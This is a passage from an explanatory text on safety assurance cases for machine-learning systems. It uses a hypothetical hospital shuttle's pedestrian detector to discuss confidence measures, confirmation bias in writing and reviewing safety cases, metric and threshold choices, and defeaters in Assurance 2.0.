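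Some critics doubt that the assumptions in a safety argument are often independent. Learning that one is false suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well, which is a reason to doubt the others. They also cite a study in which physicists were overconfident about their measurements of constants for over a century, despite independent laboratories and peer review.

A leg that proves the software free of faults can add more confidence. With independent assumptions and the same numbers, combining it with a testing leg gives 98.1 per cent confidence. But the proof needs a specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

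### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the same combination of testing and proof in more detail, for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Their model included doubt about the specification and about the test oracle, the procedure that judges whether each output is correct. To be cautious, they assumed that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a faulty specification.

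Adding the second leg of the argument often reduced doubt. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. The benefit shrank as doubts about the specification and the oracle became more closely linked. But with other starting beliefs, good results reduced confidence.

In the most striking case, an assessor begins 99.6 per cent confident in the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up 67 per cent confident. The assessor expected even a good system to fail about four times in 10,000 demands, so a working oracle should have recorded about seven failures. Because it recorded none, the assessor's belief that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent. The assessor also believes that a faulty oracle usually goes with a faulty specification, and a faulty specification with an unreliable system, so confidence in the system falls.

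The same reasoning applies to neural networks, where the labels act as the oracle. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and a detector is tested on 30,000 images. A perfect detector should disagree with about 30 labels. If the tested detector disagrees with none, it and the labeller are probably making the same mistakes, perhaps because a similar network wrote the labels.

A second leg that supports the claim on its own can also lower confidence when added to the first. In another example, an assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96 per cent. Both together raise it to only 96.7 per cent, so an assessor who already has the test results loses confidence on hearing that verification succeeded. This assessor believes that a system has less than one chance in 100 of passing verification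 against a correct specification but always passes against a faulty one, so a pass makes a faulty specification seem much more likely.

Littlewood and Wright searched for the opposite case, in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and found none. They conceded that some of the beliefs in their examples look unrealistic, and did not say whether real experts would hold similar ones. The examples show that a second leg can fail to raise confidence, but not how often this happens in practice.

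### Confirmation measures

Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of assurance case, draws on confirmation theory, in which philosophers of science have long studied how to measure the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that counting evidence is not enough and propose that assessors weigh each item before relying on it.

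They compare several measures. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

In base-10 logarithms, the thousand images of 18 people have a weight of 0.004, and the targeted test with 31 wheelchair users has a weight of 0.7. An assessor who requires a weight of at least 0.5 would reject the images and accept the test. The weights of independent items of evidence add up, so the developers could match the targeted test by filming on about 160 mornings, with 18 new people each time.

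The weight of the evidence does not depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. A hospital that was already 95 per cent confident in the detector would still be 95 per cent confident after seeing the thousand images. Someone who saw only the final figure might wrongly attribute that confidence to the images.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to judge how well evidence supports the claim that matters, not just the claim that the test directly measures. "The detector found the pedestrian in all 1,000 images" may be certain, but the images give little support to "the detector is safe on this campus". They also advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the evidence already collected. After many successful tests, another success would not be surprising even if the claim were false, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as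 analysis of the code. For a neural network, that might be a study of its internal channels, like the one that found the leg detector.

### Estimating how often an unsafe system would pass

To use the formula, an assessor has to estimate the chance that an unsafe system would produce the same evidence. This was easy in the shuttle example because we assumed that an unsafe detector misses one wheelchair user in 20. A real assessor does not know what would be wrong with an unsafe detector, so the chance is harder to estimate.

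The estimate has a large effect on the result. Suppose the assessor thinks only half of unsafe detectors have trouble with wheelchair users, and the rest have some other flaw that the test cannot reveal. An unsafe detector then passes 60 per cent of the time, and a pass raises belief from 0.5 to 0.63 instead of 0.83. If only one unsafe detector in ten has trouble with wheelchair users, belief rises to 0.52, hardly more than it did after the thousand images.

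An assessor cannot avoid the problem by assuming the worst case, an unsafe detector that passes every test. Every test would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing would provide no evidence that the detector is safe.

People also confuse the strength of evidence with the probability of a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a standard experiment about a disease that affects 1 per cent of people. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, but participants' average answer was 85 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby think participants were sensibly reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis. They take this as a sign that assessors can learn to weigh evidence, but it also shows how easily a reviewer could mistake strong evidence that a system is safe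 for a high probability that it is.

They want assessors to use the measures mainly as a way of thinking, by trying different numbers and considering how the claim might be false. They do not want a numerical threshold to decide whether evidence is good enough. This is sensible, but it means two competent assessors could disagree about the same test, with no calculation to settle the matter.

Developers could measure part of what they need. They could train 50 detectors on images without wheelchair users and count how many still pass the test. If ten do, that gives some support to the estimate of one in five. They could do the same for nine other suspected flaws, and staging 31 encounters for each would take less than two days on the track. If every unsafe detector had one of these ten flaws, and the tests were equally good at revealing each, a clean result would again raise belief to 0.83.

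But some unsafe detectors will have a flaw that is not on the list. If the assessor thinks one in four do, belief after a clean result is only 0.71. Staging more encounters for the ten listed flaws would raise it, but never above 0.8.

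## Confirmation bias in building and reviewing assurance cases

Testers can only look for flaws that somebody has thought of, so the strength of their evidence depends on how hard the developers try to imagine what could be wrong. The developers of the shuttle's detector also want the shuttle to run, so confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion already held, could unintentionally shorten their list of suspected flaws. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage this bias.

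### Leveson's argument

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Her objection has four steps:

1. The writer of a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and has the job of supporting it.
2. People with a conclusion to support look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore the rest.
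3. The reviewer sees the evidence that the writer selected and adopts the writer's point of view, instead of acting as an opponent.
4. Safety cases therefore lead people to accept unsafe systems more often than other methods of certification would.

Official definitions support the first step. Britain's Military Aviation Authority asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that an air system is safe". SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers, quotes several definitions of this kind and agrees that they may encourage bias. The British nuclear regulator instead asks for documents that describe a site's risks and the measures that reduce them, which an operator could supply without claiming that the site is safe.

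The step about reviewers matters most, because a writer's bias would do little harm if reviewers corrected it. In the email discussion *NYTimes* (2014), Andrew Rae, who later studied probative blindness, summarised Leveson as saying that the regulator ends up with the same mindset as the people who present the evidence.

Leveson wants certifiers to try to show that a system is unsafe. The shuttle's assessor would then look for pedestrians the detector misses, and a serious search that found none would count in the detector's favour. She also compares safety cases unfavourably with the US Navy's safety programme for nuclear submarines, which relies on fixed requirements and facts that inspectors can verify.

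SCSC warns that looking only for faults would introduce a negative bias instead. It prefers to have the writer argue both sides, or to have separate "safe" and "unsafe" cases, like the prosecution and defence in court. It also considers a safety case successful if the case shows that the top claim does not yet hold, because that is important to know.

Leveson's argument ends by comparing safety cases with the alternatives, so it needs evidence about both. A biased safety case might still be better than a checklist filled in by equally biased people.

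### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft maker BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports.

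Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He observed that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants, and warned that people who use Goal Structuring Notation or Claims-Argument-Evidence can end up assuming the conclusion. Leveson makes the same complaint.

But he also concluded, in a passage that Hawkins quotes, that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. He recommended keeping safety cases but shortening them and renaming them "Risk Cases". MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* instead says that his report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and blamed a "culture of paper safety". The review does condemn paper safety, but he thought that a good safety case would have found the danger.

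The Nimrod case partly supports both sides. It shows that a safety case can pass every review and still miss a fatal hazard, but it doesn't show that the format caused the failure. The belief that the aircraft was safe came from its 30 years of service, and a team that held this belief might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. The adviser's failure was also more basic than bias, because the adviser had not read the report and so could not have been misled by it.

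Developers of neural networks could easily assume that a system is safe because it has a clean record. A company that is asked for a safety case after putting a detector into thousands of cars has such a record and a strong reason not to reexamine the detector's safety.

### Experiments, interviews and one company's experience

Chris Hobbs works on safety at BlackBerry QNX, whose operating system runs in cars, trains and medical devices. In an Embedded interview, *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, he describes an exercise for demonstrating confirmation bias. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and asks them to find the rule by proposing more numbers. The rule is that each number must be larger than the one before, but people propose 12, 14 and 16, hear that these fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. Some groups get past 40 before somebody tries 137 and learns that it fits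 too.

The exercise does not translate directly to safety testing. Proposing 14 cannot expose the mistake because the true rule is broader than the guess. A false safety claim is usually too broad, so testing cases it covers can refute it. If the claim is that the detector finds everyone on the campus, a single missed pedestrian there would disprove it. But developers may choose pedestrians who are easy to detect, or explain away the ones the detector misses.

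Iflaah Salman and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 42 graduate students wrote tests for a program from its specification. The students wrote significantly more tests that confirmed the specified behaviour than tests that went beyond it, and time pressure made no clear difference. This is good evidence that people tend to test what they expect, although the participants were students. Nobody in the experiment wrote a safety case, so it does not show whether the safety-case format makes this tendency worse.

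Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reported an experiment on whether the notation used to write a safety argument influences the argument's structure. He later cited this work as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. Even strong evidence of this would mainly be a reason to change the notation. To support Leveson's conclusion, an experiment would have to compare safety cases with another certification method and count how many dangerous systems passed under each.

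The most detailed evidence comes from Hobbs's own company, BlackBerry QNX. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company wrote six assurance cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and that each one satisfied the outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, the engineers instead recorded every reason they could think of to doubt that the system was safe, then tried to eliminate each doubt, a technique called eliminative argumentation. This uncovered more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed. The engineers could not fix some of them immediately, and sent the certification body 13 requests for permission to deal with them later.

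One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers had to run whenever they submitted a code change for review. In earlier years the programmers had said they followed this rule, and a random audit had supported this. When they were asked instead whether they could think of any time they had not followed it, some said they did not always publish new results after a reviewer sent a change back. This had bothered them for some time, but they had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

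This example supports Leveson's concern about reviewers, because auditors had approved the product six times. Hobbs says the auditors could have found the problems he describes without the new technique, but did not. However, the comparison is uncontrolled, because nobody wrote a seventh case by the old method to see what another look would have found. Hobbs was also reporting on a method his own company had adopted. He does not say how many of the problems could have hurt anyone, but he thinks programmers would have reported a serious one anyway.

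Interviews with practitioners reveal less about bias, because people cannot report dangers they have overlooked. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases. Its nine interviewees generally found safety cases useful and complained mainly about poor tools, poor integration with development, and a shortage of experienced staff.

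In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research on whether safety cases work and found little serious work. The main study relied on published literature and interviewees' self-reports, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism, but point out that most other safety activities lack evidence too. They therefore want to know whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

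A direct experiment would be expensive, since few managers would pay to certify the same system twice. Habli and colleagues suggest writing down rival theories of how safety cases affect engineers, including unfavourable ones, and observing projects to see which theory fits best. One theory might be that writing the argument makes engineers notice gaps, and another that it makes them stop looking for them. BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests that either can happen, depending on the question the engineers are asked.

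### Replies to Leveson

Peter Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil platforms for the British government in the 1990s and helped develop its safety case regime. In a reply to Leveson, he disputes her statement in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He points out that she gives no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her claim.

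Wilkinson's own figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they do not allow a comparison of accident rates before and after. He accepts that major accidents are too rare to reveal the effect of safety cases, and that figures for everyday injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The accident record therefore supports neither his view nor Leveson's. In favour of safety cases, he also quotes a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found that writing a safety case was sometimes the first time a company had examined its operations in a structured way.

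Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is that regulators in Britain and Australia rigorously challenge the cases they receive. That is a good answer if the regulator is capable of it. He notes that the British and Australian regulators seemed to have higher status and pay than the American ones, at least in the past. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who asked no useful questions. To challenge the shuttle's safety case, a regulator would need people who understand image recognition well enough to think of wheelchair users when the developers have not.

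Wilkinson also argues that prescriptive rules have the same problem of proof, because they in effect promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Fixed rules suit the US Navy, which runs a few similar types of submarine, better than the oil industry, where almost every platform is different. Tracy (2014) gave Piper Alpha as an example in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, part of an email discussion among safety engineers. The platform had a water deluge system, fire-resistant living quarters, lifeboats and emergency shutdown, and probably met many prescriptive requirements, but nobody had to explain how these things together made it safe.

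This reply is especially strong for neural networks, which have no settled safety practice to write into rules. Leveson's proposal that assessors should try to show that a system is unsafe does not depend on such a practice, and the people who write safety cases could adopt it too.

Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, questions whether the problem is confirmation bias and would reserve the term for its original meaning in psychology. He cites a study that he says found no link between confirmation bias and people's ability to detect logical fallacies. But Leveson is mainly concerned about evidence left out of the argument. A reviewer could find every fallacy in the shuttle's safety case and still not learn that the detector misses wheelchair users.

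Ladkin's other objection is harder to answer. He asks why reviewers in civil aviation, which does not rely on safety cases, would be any less biased. Some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* he reports seeing no systematic difference in how assessors approach it. This is one experienced engineer's impression, but Leveson's conclusion depends on a difference that nobody has measured. He does see bias in a prescriptive standard, IEC 61508, which lets developers reuse software as "proven in use" under documentation requirements he considers weak.

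### Choices that machine learning leaves to the developer

Biased engineers testing the shuttle's braking program can skip awkward tests, but a specification determines whether each test passes. The detector's developers also have to choose the measure of success, the version of the network to submit, and sometimes the pass mark. Each of these choices can introduce bias if they make it after seeing the results.

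#### Choosing the metric

Suppose the developers test the detector on recordings of 1,000 pedestrians, and it misses 12, a rate of 1.2 per cent. Six of the misses are among 200 small, distant figures, and three are among another 100 people partly hidden behind bushes. If the developers exclude both groups, the detector has missed three people out of 700, or 0.4 per cent.

Excluding them can be honest. A distant person is not yet in danger, and the usual setting of the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, a standard public test, leaves out people less than 50 pixels tall or more than 35 per cent hidden. But developers who have just seen 12 misses will look for reasons to exclude those 12 people, and they have no similar motive to exclude people the detector found easily.

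#### Reusing the test set

Developers train many versions of a network and may be tempted to test them all on the same recordings and submit the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians. On a test of 1,000 pedestrians, each version will miss about ten on average, but if their misses are independent, the luckiest of the 20 will typically miss only about five. The developers would then report a miss rate of 0.5 per cent for a detector that misses 1 per cent in service.

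The zero-failure bound can allow for this. If the developers try k versions, the chance that at least one with a miss rate of p or worse passes n encounters is at most k times the chance for a single version, e^(−pn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

k × e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20k)/p

With k = 1, this is the 3/p rule. For the hospital's target of one miss in 10,000, the number of encounters needed is:

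| Versions tried on the same test | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 41,000 |
| 20 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 |

The amount of testing required rises slowly, so a developer could try many versions. But the formula holds only if the developers learn nothing from each failed attempt except that it failed. If they train the next version on images of the pedestrians the network missed, that version may pass because it has learned those particular people. After enough rounds, almost any network would pass, and the test would no longer provide evidence that the detector is safe.

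Developers need to study failures to fix them, so they need two sets of recordings, one of which they can use as often as they like. Someone else should keep the other, count the attempts, and report only whether each version passed. An assessor who receives a safety case with a single clean test result should therefore ask how many versions the developers tested before this one.

#### Setting thresholds afterwards

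A detector gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the shuttle brakes if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the developers set the threshold only after testing the detector on 30,000 pedestrians, and put it just below the lowest score any of them received. The detector will then catch every pedestrian in the test, whatever its quality.

The claim about missed pedestrians still holds, even though this procedure looks like cheating. The miss rate can be above p only if none of the n = 30,000 people belonged to the fraction p with the lowest scores, and the probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same as for a test without failures. A poor detector needs a low threshold, which makes it brake for shadows. The developers can measure these false stops with separate recordings, and Claim 2, which limits them, may then fail.

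Moving the pass mark is different. Claim 1.1 allows the detector to lose a pedestrian in at most one frame out of five. Suppose it loses some people in one frame out of three during testing. The engineers then recalculate how the braking program tracks people between frames and find that one in three still leaves enough time to stop. The new calculation may be correct. But if the detector had lost people in only one frame out of six, nobody would have rechecked the old calculation, and an error that made the limit too generous would have gone unnoticed. If the developers would have relaxed the limit to fit any result, an unsafe detector would pass as easily as a safe one.

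Hobbs recommends a practice that would prevent much of this. Before looking for evidence, his team shows the argument to everyone who has to accept it and asks whether they would be convinced if the evidence existed. The shuttle's developers could do the same with the pass mark, the excluded pedestrians and the number of versions they may test. They could still change these later, but only openly.

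### Safety cases drafted by language models

An engineer who asks a language model to write a safety case has usually stated the conclusion in the request. The model can then use only what is written in the documents it receives. At BlackBerry QNX, the problem with the code checks did not appear in any document and was discovered only when somebody asked the programmers the right question.

Automation could also remove some of the benefit of writing a safety case. Habli and colleagues suggest that observing projects might show that safety cases work by helping engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if a tool wrote the case. Bloomfield similarly worries about coherent documents that nobody understands.

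In 2025 Oluwafemi Odu and colleagues reported that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 could draft assurance cases by filling in standard argument patterns, but fell short of human experts. Newer models may well do better. However, a draft can follow a pattern perfectly and still leave out an inconvenient test result, so comparing drafts with patterns does not test for confirmation bias.

Language models could also help reduce the bias, because they make it easier to write the separate "unsafe" case that SCSC suggests. The shuttle's developers could ask a model for the strongest argument that their detector is dangerous, and see which points they cannot answer. Researchers could measure how well this works by planting known flaws in finished safety cases and counting how many a model finds. If the same model writes both the safety case and the criticism, both may miss the same problems, so the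 developers would still need a person or a different tool to review them.

### Hawkins's method

Hawkins proposes to reduce confirmation bias by changing how people write safety cases, without a new notation. Writers usually complete the argument and then leave the objections to a reviewer. He thinks this encourages writers to consider only what supports the argument, and means that problems emerge when the design is hard to change. In his method, the writer lists significant challenges to each level of the argument before starting the next.

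The writer can deal with a challenge in five ways: show that it is wrong, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument that explains why a doubtful element deserves belief, show that the operators will keep an assumption true, or monitor the system for signs that the challenge is justified. An independent reviewer then looks for anything the writer has missed, and the process starts again whenever the system or its use changes. The safety case records the challenges so that readers can see which doubts the writer considered.

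For the insulin pump, Hawkins lists five challenges to the first level of the argument:

- The design document may not match the pumps that the factory makes. A confidence argument covers the people and checks behind the document.
- Users may modify the pump. Tests show that it is tamper-proof, so the writer rejects this challenge.
- Users may not follow the guide. The operators have to provide training and carry out audits.
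- The hazard log may be incomplete. A confidence argument describes how the team looked for hazards, and users must report any new ones.
- Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. The writer adds this hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument.

The example shows how the method works, but not that it would find problems in practice, since Hawkins wrote both the argument and the challenges. He leaves validation to future work, which is meant to include more complex systems and trials by independent developers. Experience at BlackBerry QNX gives some support to the idea that engineers find more problems when someone asks for their doubts. But QNX asked many engineers, some of whom already had concerns. Hawkins instead asks the writer to think of the first challenges, and a writer who believes the detector is safe may mostly think of objections that are easy to answer.

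It may also be too easy to answer a challenge by describing a careful process. The shuttle's developers might raise the challenge "The training images may not cover everyone on the campus" and respond that qualified people collected the images according to a documented plan. That response would be true even if the plan had left out wheelchair users. The response to the challenge about the pump's hazard log is safer because it also requires users to report new hazards. A similar requirement for the shuttle would have the hospital record every kind of pedestrian missing from the images. The developers could then learn about the wheelchair users from the first few weeks of service, but the shuttle would already be driving among them.

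## Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

The challenges that Hawkins asks writers to list are examples of what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that links them. Two ways of writing safety cases rely heavily on defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a system might be unsafe and remove them one at a time. In Assurance 2.0, engineers still argue that the system is safe, but they follow stricter rules for each step and record every defeater they investigate.

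### Kinds of defeater

Engineers sort defeaters by the part of the argument they attack, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains. Suppose the shuttle's developers claim that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and their evidence is 30,000 staged encounters without a miss. One defeater of each kind might be:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. On a trial run with a safety driver, the shuttle failed to slow down for a patient in a wheelchair. If the detector met its target, the chance of even one miss in a trial with 300 encounters would be only 3 per cent.
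- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. A traffic cone stood two metres from the place where the volunteers crossed, and the shuttle may have braked for the cone.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. The volunteers were all hospital staff, and the detector may do worse with patients.

These doubts need different responses. If the miss on the trial run was real, the developers have to improve the detector or weaken the claim. They can settle the doubt about the cone by checking what the shuttle detected. Staging another 30,000 encounters with the same volunteers would not help with the doubt about patients.

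The terms vary between authors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make the same division and treat merely insufficient evidence as undercut.

### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the approach with a newly installed electric light. The argument starts from the claim that the light is faulty. The fault could be in the bulb, the switch or the wiring, so the electrician rules out each in turn.

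Engineers' confidence in the claim should grow as they remove doubts. Goodenough and colleagues proposed recording this confidence as a "Baconian probability", written x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the number identified. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that x|y means "x out of y", not a probability in the usual sense, and that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds.

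This makes the score easy to misread. Suppose the shuttle's developers list 20 doubts and resolve 19, and the one left is that the detector may miss wheelchair users. Their score of 19|20 looks excellent. They could raise it to 23|24 by splitting the resolved doubt "the lens may be dirty" into five, one for each kind of dirt. An engineer who thinks of a new and serious doubt would instead lower it to 19|21, although the team now knows more. The list of doubts is therefore more useful to a reviewer than the score.

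Hobbs says that when BlackBerry QNX used this method, the engineers raised many possible problems and eliminated most of them. For example, they asked whether the document that tells customers about known bugs was complete, accurate and on time. They found that the company had not always published it on schedule, so managers now review its timing every quarter.

Another doubt concerned fault injection, in which engineers introduce errors into the operating system's core to see how it copes. The team asked whether these errors resembled the random ones in customers' products. The tests were not truly representative, so the team took steps to make them more realistic but could not eliminate the doubt. The doubt in premise 4 about neural networks is of the same kind, but this one arose with conventional software.

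### The structure of an Assurance 2.0 case

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 because they had seen existing assurance cases work poorly on new problems such as autonomous systems driven by machine learning. In an ordinary case, the subclaims make the claim above them probable. The main change in Assurance 2.0 is that the subclaims should guarantee that claim wherever possible, which makes the step deductive.

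A deductive step usually needs an extra claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim. In the insulin pump example, the writer argued that the pump was safe because three hazards were under control. This follows only if there are no other hazards, so an Assurance 2.0 case would state that as a side-claim and require evidence for it. Somebody who remembers that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions could then dispute that specific claim. If the writer cannot yet complete a step, a side-claim reading "something missing here" marks the gap.

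The writer may use only five kinds of step. Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. Substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about another, such as from the tested pump to the pump on the ward. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard. Calculation derives one quantity from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test report or other record.

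#### Theories

A step also needs a reason why it holds, and Assurance 2.0 puts longer reasons in separate documents called theories. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this with an example from Michael Holloway's tutorial on assurance cases, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The case for Tim is that he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing in his life that might distract him. The father could reasonably wonder whether these are the right points and whether they are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a theory of safe driving by young men, based on accident statistics, and the case for Tim would cite it. The case would still need side-claims that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

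Theories matter most where the argument moves from a measurement to the claim it is meant to support. For example, programmers often use a criterion called MC/DC to measure how thoroughly their tests exercise each condition in a program's decisions. A high score describes only the tests. The theory of MC/DC explains why requirements-based tests with full coverage show that the program contains no unintended functions. Assessors then use the confirmation measures already described to weigh how well the evidence supports this claim about the program.

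#### Recording doubts

Anyone reviewing the case can attach a defeater to any part of it. Clarissa, the software that supports the method, marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. Until a defeater is investigated, the claim it applies to is marked unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on that claim. One open doubt about the shuttle's test data therefore leaves the top claim unsupported, even if the evidence about the brakes is perfect.

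Bloomfield and colleagues show how this works for the electric light. The argument is that the light is fine because the bulb, switch and wiring are fine. A reviewer objects that all three may work today and fail next week. The objection is justified, so the electrician replaces the top claim with the claim that the light will keep working for a stated time, and adds evidence that the bulb will last. If the objection had been mistaken, the electrician would have refuted it and left it in the file for later readers with the same worry.

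If a reviewer shows that the shuttle's training images leave out wheelchair users, then Claim 1.2 is false. The shuttle might still be safe, because the detector might recognise wheelchair users anyway. Clarissa's rules therefore mark the claims above it in the argument as unsupported (not yet justified) rather than false.

Assurance 2.0 also allows eliminative argumentation. The writer attaches a defeater, such as "the system is unsafe", that states the exact opposite of a claim, then establishes the claim by refuting the defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer a positive argument, but accept that the negative form can help counter confirmation bias.

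#### The standard of justification

A finished case must be indefeasible, a term from the philosophy of knowledge meaning that its justification is so strong that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is stricter than logical validity, which requires only that the claims fit together. It is also stricter than soundness, which adds that reviewers must accept the reason given for each step, because reviewers could accept every step and still suspect that new data would change their minds.

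Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can remove every doubt. Their example is a system built to survive two faults because experience suggests it will meet no more than two, though it could meet three. The assessors estimate how likely three faults are and how much harm they would do. If the risk is small enough, they can accept it as a residual doubt, and if not, the engineers have to change the design. Either way, the assessors have to decide consciously and record the decision, so a doubt that nobody thought of does not count as a residual doubt.

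### One branch of the shuttle's argument

Claim 1.3, about the trained network's performance, can follow the pattern of an example in the 2020 paper, which concerns random testing of the kind used in the nuclear industry. The shuttle's developers begin with a report that the detector passed 30,000 tests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody minds failures along the way. The claim therefore has to be that the passes came in a row and that there were no other failures. The branch might then read:

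- Claim 1.3: For the next year, the network in the shuttle misses at most one in 10,000 of the people who step into its path on the campus route in daylight.
  - Claim A: The tested network misses at most one in 10,000 people on the test track.
    - Claim B: The tested network detected 30,000 staged pedestrians in a row, and no other tests failed.
    - Side-claim: The test log is correct, and the encounters were independent.
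  - Side-claim: The network in the shuttle is the one the developers tested.
  - Side-claim: People on the campus are no harder to detect than those on the track, and will remain so for a year.

The test log supports Claim B. The step from Claim B to Claim A relies on the theory behind the zero-failure bound, which gives 95 per cent confidence. The step from Claim A to Claim 1.3 relies on the last two side-claims. The developers and a reviewer now look for defeaters, and might record the following:

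| Doubt | What they find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle braked for the traffic cone | Volunteers carried radio tags, and the detector placed each person within 50 centimetres of the tag | Refuted |
| The shuttle runs a different network from the one tested | The two files are identical | Refuted |
| Earlier versions took the same test | Two did, and both failed | Justified: the test now needs 41,000 encounters |
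| The test left out wheelchair users | None took part | Justified: the test needs a further 600 encounters with wheelchair users |
| The encounters were not independent | 30 volunteers crossed 1,000 times each | Unresolved |
| The campus has kinds of pedestrian that nobody staged | Nobody can list every kind | Unresolved |

The developers can settle the first four doubts with some work, but not the last two. Two of the first four reveal faults in the original argument.

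The 30,000 crossings support a miss rate below one in 10,000 if every crossing counts as a separate test, but only below one in ten if only the number of volunteers counts. The right figure depends on which differences between crossings affect the network. A new coat, for example, might or might not make a crossing a new test. The doubt about unlisted kinds of pedestrian raises the same question, because an unlisted kind matters only if it differs from the staged ones in a way that affects the network.

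The developers would need a theory of which differences matter, so that testing each of them would be enough. For ordinary software, MC/DC partly provides one, because the conditions written in the program show which cases it treats differently. A neural network does the same arithmetic on every image, so one or two images run almost every line of its code. Full code coverage would therefore be almost no evidence of how the network handles pedestrians. Burton's causal model comes closer, but it depends on engineers having found every important cause of failure.

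Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about AI systems in general. They are concerned that current assurance methods "lack theories that would allow behaviours to be adequately assured". Developers mostly rely on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence, and call for theories that would connect test results to behaviour in use.

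Without such a theory, Claim 1.3 stays unsupported and so does the shuttle's top claim. The hospital could try to accept the doubt about unlisted pedestrians as residual. On the earlier estimate, unlisted kinds make up about 0.2 per cent of encounters. If known kinds account for half of the permitted one miss in 10,000, the detector can be allowed to miss at most one in 40 of the unlisted pedestrians. Nobody has tested the detector on unlisted kinds, so the hospital has no direct evidence that it meets this limit. The developers could leave several known kinds out of the training images and count how often the resulting network misses them. This would give the hospital a rough miss rate for unlisted kinds, provided that they are no stranger than the ones left out.

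### Keeping track of defeaters

A large safety case may have hundreds of defeaters, and some will appear only after the system is in use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to rank them so that developers investigate the most significant first. Under Assurance 2.0, developers must still refute or accept every defeater before the top claim counts as supported.

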